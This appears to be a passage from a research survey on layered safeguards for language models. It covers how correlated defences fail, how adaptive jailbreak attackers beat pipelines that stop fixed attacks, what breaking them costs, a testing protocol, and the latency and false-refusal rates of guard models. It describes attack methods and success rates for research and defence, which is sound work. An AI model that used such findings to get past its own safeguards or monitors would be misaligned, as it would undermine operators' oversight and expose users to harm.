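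### Two runs of the same attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed first compared the lists of harmful behaviours that got past each safeguard in the separate attacks. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the correlations between these lists were 0.49 to 0.65. Without a control, these correlations do not prove that the safeguards have similar blind spots.

The control was the same attack on the undefended model. The lists of successful behaviours from pairs of these runs had an average correlation of 0.62, even though there were no safeguards to share a weakness. Ten of the 15 pairs of safeguards fell below this level. The highest exceeded it by 0.03, which is less than the differences of up to 0.09 among the three estimates of the control. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any pair shares a weakness beyond what the attack and the model produce alone. It does not show that the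 safeguards are independent either, because independent failures would have a correlation near zero.

Two control runs can give a misleading baseline. With two runs, no pair of safeguards exceeded the control, but a third run lowered the control's average, and five pairs then exceeded it. The comparison was useless on Llama-2 because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviours, so a few chance successes had a large effect. The control's three estimates for that model ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

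Grading errors also add noise. When the grader judged the same answer twice, its two verdicts differed 4.7% of the time. It also sometimes refused to grade an answer, mostly when an attack had succeeded. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards, so the researchers used another LLM to grade those answers. One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers, mainly the hardest to grade, and judged more of them harmful than the graders had. With these labels, the measured attack success rate rose by up to six percentage points, and no pair exceeded the control. Errors of this size cannot explain the gap between 3% and 74%, but they could matter for differences of a few points.

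### Behaviours that are easy to obtain

Most of the correlation between safeguards on Vicuna arises because the model complies readily with some harmful requests and hardly ever with others, so separate attacks tend to succeed on the same ones. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for separately written programs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the undefended model complied with each request, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17, a drop of 71%. On Llama-2 the drop was only 34%.

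Other estimates of the role of difficulty vary widely, partly because researchers measure difficulty in different ways:

- Yang rated an attack as difficult if many of the other stages missed it. On this measure, difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses. The share depended on which stages Yang used for the rating and on how "review" counted.
- Kohli rated a question as difficult if people disagreed about the answer. For the main set of questions, this explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

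Questions that are hard for people may be easy for an LLM, and vice versa, so Kohli's measure could miss much of what makes questions hard for the judges. None of these studies can prove that the remaining overlap comes from a shared flaw. Yang examined one possible cause, disguised commands, and found that two judges missed the same attack less often when it contained an encoded or indirect command, though there were very few such cases.

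When two safeguards fail together, the same number of attacks get through whatever the cause, but the remedy may depend on the cause. If two safeguards fail together because the model complies too easily, training the model to refuse those requests may help more than replacing one filter with another.

### Safeguards that hardly changed anything

Attacking each safeguard separately produces different prompts for each one, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested all the safeguards on the same prompts. They collected the 800 final prompts from one set of searches, 100 for each safeguard and 100 for the undefended model, and ran every prompt through every safeguard on Vicuna.

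| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Correlation with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.00 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.00 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.94 |
| Priming prompt | 0 | 0.65 |
| Perturbation vote | 0 | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.07 |

Four of the seven safeguards passed nearly every prompt on to the model unchanged. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe failed on exactly the same prompts because neither blocked anything, and both results were those of the undefended model. The match is therefore not evidence that the two share a specific blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in every such test to identify safeguards that block little or nothing.

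The number of prompts a defence blocks can also be a misleading measure of how many successful attacks it prevents. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its results still had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the undefended model. The model would have refused nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded without it.

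These results help explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Yang's rules caught 87% of harmful actions that were not written to avoid them. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a standard string of improbable text, which were not aimed at it, but none of the 100 fluent prompts that the search had tailored to it. Yang acknowledges that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. If attackers rewrote every action this way and Opus still caught as many as before, the rules and Opus together would miss 10.5% of attacks instead of 1.3%.

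Alotaibi and Ahmed's method, by contrast, works best on weak safeguards, because a safeguard that blocks almost everything leaves too few failures to compare. They did not test hand-written rules about actions, so their results do not contradict Yang's finding that rules and judges can complement each other against attacks that do not adapt.

### The assembled pipeline against its parts

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked several assembled pipelines. For comparison, they predicted each result from the separate attacks by counting the behaviours on which every member had failed. The table shows the results for Vicuna, with 300 attempts per pipeline.

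| Pipeline | Predicted from the parts | Best single member | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation vote | 59% | 65% | 66% |

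In the five pipelines without the guard model, the prediction was too optimistic by 7 to 10 percentage points, and each of these gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. One cause is the randomness of the search, as in the earlier example of two filters that never block anything.

None of the four pairs did better than its better member alone. The six safeguards together improved on the best single one by about 7 points, but the predicted improvement was 17. On Llama-2, the same six let through 6.3% of attacks, against a predicted 1.3%. The best single safeguard let through 5.3%, so adding the other five brought no measurable benefit there.

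With the guard model included, attacks succeeded so rarely that the test could not distinguish the full pipeline from the guard model alone. On Llama-2, none of the 300 attacks on the full pipeline succeeded, but the undefended model resisted 85% of attacks and the guard model alone let through only 1.3%. These figures come from the genetic algorithm, which was the less effective attack on the guard.

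An earlier version of the study shows how much such results depend on the experimental settings. In that version, the search found no prompt that got past the six safeguards, although the separate attacks implied a success rate of 19%. Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded that predictions from the parts were too pessimistic. After they changed the filter thresholds and corrected a flaw in how the searches generated random numbers, the predictions were too optimistic instead. When a search finds no successful prompt, the pipeline may be strong or the search may be too weak.

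### Refusals that no single safeguard causes

Combining the safeguards also increased false refusals. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards separately on Vicuna, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused with at least one of them. The combined pipeline refused all 60 of these and 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself, for a total of 83.

The 60% prediction assumes that each safeguard makes the same decision in the pipeline as it does alone, but the priming prompt and the perturbation vote change how the model answers. Together they caused refusals that neither caused separately, and the probes then read internal values that the other safeguards had already altered. Overlap between the safeguards should have lowered the combined refusal rate, since independent refusals at the same individual rates would have given 81%, but the interactions more than cancelled that reduction.

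This problem could not arise in Yang's study because the rules and the judges gave verdicts on each action without changing it. Combining their separate verdicts therefore gives the same result as running them in sequence. The rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, and six of these were on the same actions, so a pipeline of the two would raise 28. An operator can predict a pipeline's false alarms from its stages' separate verdicts only if no stage rewrites the text or changes the model's behaviour.

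Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the assembled pipeline on 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The pipeline refused 398 of them (99.5%), while the predicted rate was 90% and the undefended model refused 16%. On Llama-2, the pipeline refused every harmless prompt in both sets. Without the safeguards, Llama-2 already refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of those from OR-Bench, which left little room to measure the safeguards' effect.

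Refusals would probably be less frequent in ordinary traffic, because both sets contain prompts that resemble harmful ones. The researchers set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block about 1% of general requests, but the probe blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Even so, the full pipeline compares poorly with the guard model alone, which let through 3% of the genetic algorithm's attacks and refused 26% of the matched prompts. Adding the other six safeguards raised refusals to 83% without measurably reducing successful attacks.

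## Tests by attackers who adapt to the whole pipeline

Attackers can see whether a message got through and, if it didn't, change it and try again, usually without knowing or caring which stage stopped it. Tests of separate stages leave out this retrying, which is one reason Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate attacks made their pipeline look stronger than it was. Tests with fixed attacks also leave it out. Meta's normaliser and the agent pipelines of Chen and colleagues both did worse against attacks devised to beat them than against fixed ones.

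An adaptive test has to target the pipeline as deployed, including the order of its stages, its thresholds, the reply a blocked user sees, and what happens when a guard model times out. The success rate also depends on what the attacker knew and how many attempts were allowed, so a figure such as 10% is hard to interpret unless the tester reports both.

### Three combined defences for images

Researchers who worked on image classifiers asked early on whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and its defences:

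- **Simplified copies.** The system classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the answers differ too much.
- **Specialists.** A general classifier votes with others trained on groups of classes that attacks tend to confuse.
- **Detectors.** Three separately developed detectors examine the image, and any one of them can reject it.

The attacker defeated all three, and succeeded on every image in the tests of the first two. A success rate of 100% cannot show whether combining defences helped, so He and colleagues also measured how much the attacker had to change each image. In the table, a higher number means a larger change.

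| Combination | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified copies | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Simplified copies | Small photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | Not given | 2.50 |
| Detectors | Small photographs | 0.11 | Not given | 0.18 |

On images of digits, the attacker had to make changes 23% larger to beat the two kinds of simplified copy together than to beat colour reduction alone. On photographs, the combination was easier to beat than colour reduction alone. The combination's developers had reported that it detected fixed attacks with 99.74% accuracy.

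The three detectors also shared many failures. Attacks written for either of two detectors fooled the third at least 92% of the time, so the third could add little protection against those attacks. But attacks written for the third fooled the other two only about 20% of the time.

These distortion figures do not carry over to text, where an attacker has to change whole characters or words rather than adjust pixels slightly. The attacker also had complete knowledge, which few spammers have. But the experiment established a way to test combined defences, by attacking them together and comparing the effort with that needed to beat the strongest one alone.

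In 2020, Nicholas Carlini, one of the 2017 team, worked with Florian Tramèr and two others to explain how to run such tests. According to NIST, their attacks got past 13 published defences. The developers of those defences had already tried to test them adaptively, but their tests were incomplete, so Tramèr and his colleagues concentrated on method. In their view, an attack has to be designed for the particular defence and should cover all of it, including any step that alters the input.

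Work on LLMs has since produced similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that a safeguard pipeline could stop every fixed attack on a set of harmful requests and still fail on most of those requests against an attack designed for the pipeline. The study was by the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

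### Ten attempts against a layered defence

The clearest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks on one small pipeline comes from Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They protected two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, without retraining them. Their pipeline has two stages:

1. **Input hardening.** The system puts markers around the user's message, tells the model to treat everything inside them as data, and adds a reminder of its safety rules. The markers are a form of Spotlighting.
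2. **Output check.** The same model rereads its answer in a new context that does not contain the user's message. If it judges the answer harmful, the system sends a refusal instead.

The fixed test used one prompt for each of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. In the adaptive test, another small language model had ten attempts at each request. This attacker had no information about which defence was in place and no access to the system's instructions. After each attempt, it received the reply the pipeline released and was told whether the attempt had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded at least once.

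| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Safety reminder only | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting only | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered pipeline | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

On Qwen, attack success against the pipeline rose from 9.7% to 45.0%, so an operator who had seen only the first figure would have badly overestimated the pipeline's strength. The pipeline still had the lowest attack success rate on both Qwen and Llama, but its 4.7-point lead over the safety reminder on Llama could be due to chance.

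On Qwen, attack success rose by 40 points with no defence and by 35 with the pipeline, so most of the increase reflects a stronger attacker rather than a failure of the defence. The pipeline blocked 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded with fixed prompts, and 39% with ten attempts. On Llama, that share fell only from 82% to 75%.

Fixed prompts can also hide differences between defences. On Llama, the safety reminder and Spotlighting had similar failure rates against fixed prompts, at 8.0% and 7.0%. When the attacker had ten attempts, Spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker can gradually persuade a model to stop treating a message as data, whereas a plain safety rule gives the attacker less to argue against.

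### Which layer did the work

The researchers saved every answer that the output check blocked, so they could calculate how the hardening would have performed without the check. With fixed prompts on Qwen, Spotlighting alone let through 20.3% of attacks. Adding a second input defence, the safety reminder, lowered this to 18.3%, and then also adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. On Llama, the check lowered the rate from 6.0% to 4.0%.

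Bayoumi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each layer depends on. Both input defences need the model to keep following an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The check avoids this problem because the model rereads its answer without the attacker's message. However, it relies on the model's ability to recognise harm, which may be why the pipeline held up so differently on the two models.

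They also cite overlap between the input defences as evidence of a common weakness. Of the requests on which the adaptive attacker beat Spotlighting, it also beat the safety reminder on 73%. But it beat the reminder on 60% of all requests, so an overlap of about 60% would occur even if the failures were independent. The figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.3, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 when the researchers repeated one attack on the same configuration and about a quarter of the outcomes changed. As in the work of Alotaibi and Ahmed, differences in how easily the model complies with each request could account for all of the overlap. The two-point gain from adding a second input defence is better evidence that the two do much the same job.

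Each layer's contribution is known only for fixed prompts. No adaptive attack targeted the hardening alone or the check alone, so it is uncertain how much the check adds against such attacks. The best available comparison is the 11.7-point difference between the full pipeline and Spotlighting on Qwen.

To spare harmless requests, an earlier version of the pipeline applied the hardening only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues therefore removed it and applied both layers to every request. With fixed prompts on Qwen, attack success was 26.3% for the earlier version and 9.7% for the final one, but the final version also had a new output check, so removing the classifier explains only part of the difference.

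### Extra attempts or extra information

An attacker with ten attempts has more chances than a fixed prompt and can also learn from the replies. Bayoumi and colleagues separated these two advantages by hiding the replies in a test on 100 requests to Qwen, so the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed.

| Attacker | No defence | Layered pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
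| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Most of the increase came from repeated attempts. Letting the attacker see the replies added two successes without a defence and seven against the pipeline. Either difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real benefit to the attacker, particularly against the pipeline. Still, an operator should not expect much from making refusals less informative.

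Repeating a request helps an attacker even without any skill. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared fixed attacks under the same query limit. As a control, they sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to undefended models and counted a request as successful if any of the replies was harmful.

| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% |
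| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 8% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 11% |

An LLM's replies vary at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. If every attempt on Vicuna had the same independent chance of success, a success rate of 58% after five attempts would rise to 93% after fifteen. The measured rate is 83%, because some requests are harder than others. Published success rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same number of attempts.

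More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Bayoumi and colleagues used one classifier to grade all the answers, and argue that its errors do not affect their comparisons. This is plausible for comparisons between defences, but less so for comparisons between fixed and adaptive attacks. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of failed attempts as successes, it would add at most one percentage point to the result for a single prompt, but up to 9.6 points over ten attempts. Such errors may account for part of the measured rise, but a 1% error rate could not explain all of it.

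In other respects, the study probably understates what an attacker could do, because it used a small attacking model and allowed only ten attempts. Reusing attacks written for another system would have been an even weaker test. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when the researchers sent them once to Llama behind the same defence.

### False refusals from the two layers

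Bayoumi and colleagues measured false refusals on 250 prompts from the XSTest benchmark that are harmless but resemble harmful ones. The table shows the percentage refused.

| Defence | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Safety reminder only | 10.8 | 22.8 |
| Spotlighting only | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Layered pipeline | 19.6 | 25.6 |

The pipeline raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 points on Qwen and nearly 18 on Llama, but raised refusals of the matching harmful prompts by only 1.5 points on each model. As with OR-Bench, refusal rates in ordinary traffic would be much lower.

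The output check caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. The rest came from the hardening, which gave less protection than the output check, or from the model's own caution. An output check without hardening might therefore offer a better balance between protection and false refusals, but the researchers did not test it.

They also report that stronger defences provide less protection for each extra point of false refusals. On Qwen, each extra point came with an 11.7-point drop in adaptive attack success for the safety reminder, 6.3 for Spotlighting and 2.9 for the pipeline. The 11.7 figure is based on only three additional refusals. On Llama, the corresponding figures are 2.1, 2.9 and 2.0, so the pattern does not hold there.

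### What a higher cost to the attacker is worth

Adaptive tests should measure how much effort an attack took, as well as whether it succeeded. If a patient attacker eventually beats every defence, a test that records only success makes all defences look equally useless, which leads to the objection that adaptive tests demand too much.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) gives the defender the advantage because an attack has to cross every layer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, stresses that an attacker needs only one technique that works, while the defender has to resist many. Both are right, since the first describes a single attempt and the second a whole campaign. If a pipeline stops 99% of attempts and every attempt is independent, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. Adding an independent stage that misses 20% of attacks raises this to 500. For someone who spends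 five minutes on each attempt, the work grows from about 8 hours to 42. The increase hardly matters to someone using a program that sends thousands of messages an hour, unless the operator limits the rate or closes accounts. An attacker who learns from failures needs fewer attempts in either case.

Real systems have become harder to break. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a way to get answers to requests about biological misuse from the first model, and more than seven hours for the second. The institute links such progress to additional layers of safeguards, better safety training and faster repair of known holes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of layering. By then, the institute had also found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful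 requests, in every system it had tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Anthropic has published figures for successive versions of its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to look for universal jailbreaks and counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

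| Safeguards | Queries by attackers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The single classifier did better than the pair because it could interpret an answer in light of the request. The text a stage can read may therefore matter more than the number of stages. However, two vulnerabilities are a small sample. If the first two systems were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the single classifier would occur about one time in four. Those two systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed before the test of the cascade. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack on the cascade that drew fully detailed answers to all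 eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Layers can also limit the damage when an attack succeeds. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* had attackers try to extract a secret and scored each leak from 0 to 1. Each defence that relied on the model's obedience eventually allowed a leak that scored 0.9 or more. A combination of these defences still leaked, but its worst score in 5,000 attacks was 0.10.

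In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated how much money an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field. In July 2026, the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences, although the models also differ in other ways.

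These estimates come from fixed attacks combined at random. The researchers excluded methods that revise an attack in response to the target, so an adaptive attacker might pay much less. Choosing the combinations by hand was already much more effective. With half as many candidates, an expert found 385 working jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 63 from random combinations, and 231 for Gemini, compared with 18. Timm and colleagues also warn that someone whom one model refuses can try another. Raising the cost of attacking one system may therefore move the harm elsewhere instead of preventing it.

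Whether safeguards take enough effort to bypass depends on what the attacker stands to gain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this. Red-team members act as attackers and record how many harmful requests they get answered as they spend more time. The developer combines these results with expert estimates of how long real attackers would persist and how much time the model would save them. If getting past the safeguards takes 50 hours and the answers save 40, the attacker gains nothing by using the model.

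This reasoning fails once an attack is public, because only the first attacker has to do the full work of finding it. The 10-minute success in the AI Security Institute's comparison used a weakness that was already public. Similarly, a spammer who finds one wording that gets past a filter can send the same message to millions of people. The effort needed for the first success protects the operator only if a fix follows quickly. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer pay for reported jailbreaks and update its models every 24 hours.

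### A protocol for testing a pipeline

The experiments in this and earlier sections suggest six requirements for a useful test.

1. **Freeze the configuration.** The tester records the version of every model, the order of the stages, the thresholds, the instructions and the behaviour on errors, and changes nothing during the test. Account bans are an exception, because they would keep interrupting the search. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling attackers when they would have lost an account and adding the delay to their time. A second team measures how long it takes to obtain a new account.

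2. **Attack the undefended model too.** It should face the same attacker with the same number of attempts. Without this control, the rise from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen would look like the collapse of the defence. Repeated runs show how much results vary by chance.

3. **Remove each stage in turn.** A pipeline with *k* stages then needs *k* + 2 configurations: the whole, the undefended model, and one with each stage missing. Replaying saved attacks is cheap but tests only those attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), attack success on prompts sampled from earlier red-teaming was 14% with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. A new search against each configuration would show whether attackers can find a way around the stages that remain. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* also recommends recording which layer stopped each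 attempt, since one overall rate cannot show whether a defence or the model's own refusal was responsible.

4. **State the attacker's budget.** The report should give the number of attempts, the hours spent, what the attacker knew and what it saw after each attempt, and show how success grows with the number of attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, one defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277, and the worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95. The researchers warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can greatly overstate protection. A set of unfamiliar fixed attacks is still worth running alongside, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* notes, it measures how well a defence generalises, while a renewed attack measures whether the defence has opened new weaknesses.

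5. **Send legitimate traffic through the same pipeline.** The test needs both ordinary and borderline requests, and many of them. If the pipeline refuses none of 300 legitimate requests, its true refusal rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a refusal.

6. **Measure latency during the same runs.** The tester should report the median and a high percentile for both legitimate and attack traffic, at the load expected in use. Otherwise an operator could choose a configuration for its security and then have to weaken it because it is too slow.

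Such a test is affordable for small models. Bayoumi and colleagues completed eight adaptive runs in 165 hours, at about four minutes per harmful request, using one consumer graphics card and a laptop to grade the answers. At that speed, testing five configurations of a three-stage pipeline on 300 requests would take 100 hours, or about 12 days if run three times. Larger models would need more hardware, and human attackers would cost far more.

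## Latency, throughput and false refusals measured in serving systems

Published figures on how defences affect latency, throughput and false refusals come from laboratory benchmarks and production systems. In a benchmark, researchers send prepared prompts to a system, often one at a time. In production, real users send requests at irregular intervals, and nearly all of the requests are legitimate. Some figures cover a whole pipeline and others a single stage. Most of the latencies below were measured in the laboratory, and the production figures mainly concern false refusals.

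### A three-stage filter in the laboratory

Majhi and colleagues built GuardChain to find out how many prompts a system can screen without a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs guard models. It has three stages:

1. **Search patterns.** A filter looks for phrases typical of prompt injection and for commands to the computer's operating system. It takes less than 1 ms.
2. **A word-count classifier.** LightGBM runs on an ordinary processor and scores each remaining prompt between 0 and 1. It blocks prompts above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and escalates the rest.
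3. **A guard model.** Mamba-130M, a small language model trained to recognise jailbreaks, decides the escalated prompts on a GPU.

The researchers collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them malicious, and kept 5,924 for testing. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attacks caught, so it falls if a filter misses attacks or blocks harmless prompts.

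| Design | F1 | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 49.4 ms |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 24.3 ms |
| Patterns and LightGBM | 0.909 | 32.4 ms |
| All three stages | 0.911 | 32.8 ms |

The patterns decided about 18% of the prompts and LightGBM 80%, so only 2% reached Mamba on the GPU. The pipeline was still slower and less accurate than running Mamba on every prompt. It was slower because LightGBM takes twice as long as Mamba, the same problem as in COGNIT-Guard. A support vector machine, another word-count classifier, scored 0.964 in 3.4 ms. If it replaced LightGBM and escalated 8% of prompts, the mean latency would be about 5 ms.

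The loss of accuracy seems to come from the patterns, since adding them to LightGBM lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909. LightGBM alone wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless prompts. If the patterns can only block, and the pipeline catches as many attacks as LightGBM does, the published scores imply that the pipeline wrongly blocked about 18% of harmless prompts. A test on prompts disguised with digits in place of letters, typos and invisible characters also suggests that the patterns cause the loss. The patterns decided fewer than 5% of these prompts, and adding them to LightGBM lowered F1 by only 0.006.

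Majhi and colleagues estimate that a million requests cost $2.77 with LightGBM and $6.80 with Mamba. They multiplied the time per request by the price of renting a machine, which assumes that each machine handles one request at a time. A busy GPU would process requests in batches, so its real cost per request could be much lower. The estimates also combine times measured on powerful machines with the prices of smaller ones, so the dollar amounts are rough.

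### When the prompts come from new sources

In a second test, the word-count classifiers were trained on four of the sources and tested on 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts from the other five. LightGBM alone caught only 26% of the attacks, and the full pipeline's F1 fell to 0.573. LightGBM made the final decision on 80% of the prompts and the patterns on none. Most of LightGBM's mistakes were the confident "benign" verdicts described earlier.

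The width of the escalation band mattered much more here than in the first test. Narrowing it from 0.35–0.65 to 0.45–0.55 lowered F1 on the new sources from 0.573 to 0.478. On familiar prompts, the same change saved about a millisecond and altered F1 by only 0.001. An operator who tuned the band on familiar prompts would therefore probably choose the narrow one and get worse results on new attacks.

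Prompts from new sources also increase the amount of hardware the last stage needs. Mamba received 2% of the familiar prompts and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. If the pipeline received 1,000 prompts a second and Mamba took 24.3 ms on each one that reached it, without batching, familiar prompts would use about half of one GPU's time and unfamiliar prompts would need about five GPUs.

Mamba alone had an F1 of 0.981 on the new sources, but this is weak evidence for dropping the first two stages. Majhi and colleagues point out that a filter that blocked everything would score 0.985, because 97% of the prompts were attacks. Mamba's precision and detection rate imply that it wrongly blocked about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. Its score may also be inflated, because the researchers used one trained version of Mamba throughout, and its training data may have included prompts from the five "new" sources.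 Including those sources in training raised the F1 of Gemma-2B, a larger guard model, from 0.795 to 0.997.

### One guard call under rising load

*Persona Guardrail* describes a guard that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. The guard compares each request, and then each answer, with a list of what the agent is supposed to do. The latency test ran the guard model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on a single accelerator chip.

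| Latency of one guard call | At 5 to 50 calls a second |
|---|---|
| Median | 19–25 ms |
| P90 | 57–61 ms |
| P99 | 77–104 ms |

These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. The median and P90 hardly changed as the load rose, but P99 passed 100 ms at 30 calls a second. At 300 interactions a second, with a check before and after each one, the guard must handle 600 calls a second. Keeping P90 within 100 ms at that load takes 12 accelerators, while keeping P99 within the same limit takes more than 20.

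A model with 30 billion parameters can answer this fast for three reasons. It generates only one token, "allow" or "block", and generating tokens one after another is the slow part of running an LLM. Every request also shares the same instructions and policy text, which make up 93% of the input tokens. The server processes this text once and stores the results, so for an input of 1,000 tokens it has to process only about 70 new ones. The model also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

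The shared prefix saves time only if it comes first and stays exactly the same. If an operator put a timestamp at the top of the guard's instructions, the server would have to reprocess everything after it whenever the time changed.

Uber also considered false refusals when choosing the model. In an earlier comparison, the fastest candidate, Qwen2.5-3B, had a median latency of 81 ms but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 95 ms and approved at least 99%. Its median was 19 to 25 ms in the later load test, so latency depends on the set-up as well as the model.

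In production, the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. Uber checks such rates by having a stronger model judge a sample of traffic without access to the guard's decisions. People then review the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree. On *Persona Guardrail*'s benchmark, which contains many borderline requests, the guard wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. Adding a list of forbidden requests to the list of permitted ones reduced wrongly allowed messages from 4.7% to 2.0% but raised false refusals to 8.2%.

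A limit on input length may cause further refusals. To keep latency predictable, the system rejects guard inputs longer than 4,096 tokens without running the model, and 2.1% of production inputs are longer than that. If the agent refuses those requests and most of them are legitimate, the limit turns away more legitimate users than the guard does.

### Monitoring an answer while the model writes it

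Checking an answer as it streams spreads the delay over the whole response. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, attached a small module to an LLM to read its internal values and check every token before the user sees it. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on one A800 GPU, handling one request at a time.

With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,024, monitoring increased the mean time per request by 12.4%, from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds. This added about 2.3 ms per token, and the increase per token was nearly the same for prompts of 128 to 2,048 tokens. The wait for the first token rose from 104 to 127 ms. For the shortest prompts it nearly doubled, from 25 to 46 ms, although a user would hardly notice the extra 21 ms.

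The researchers ran each of 20 harmless prompts five times with the monitor and five times without it. They made the model write answers of equal length and kept alarms from stopping generation, so the difference between the two sets of runs comes from the monitoring itself. However, they sent only one request at a time, so the test cannot show how the monitor affects throughput on a busy server.

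Checking every token also gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. On one benchmark, a monitor trained to estimate where the harm in an answer begins raised an alarm at some point in 38 of 467 safe answers (8.1%). A version trained to treat every token of a harmful answer as harmful did so in 137 of them (29%). The two versions differ only in their training, so reducing false alarms this way adds no latency.

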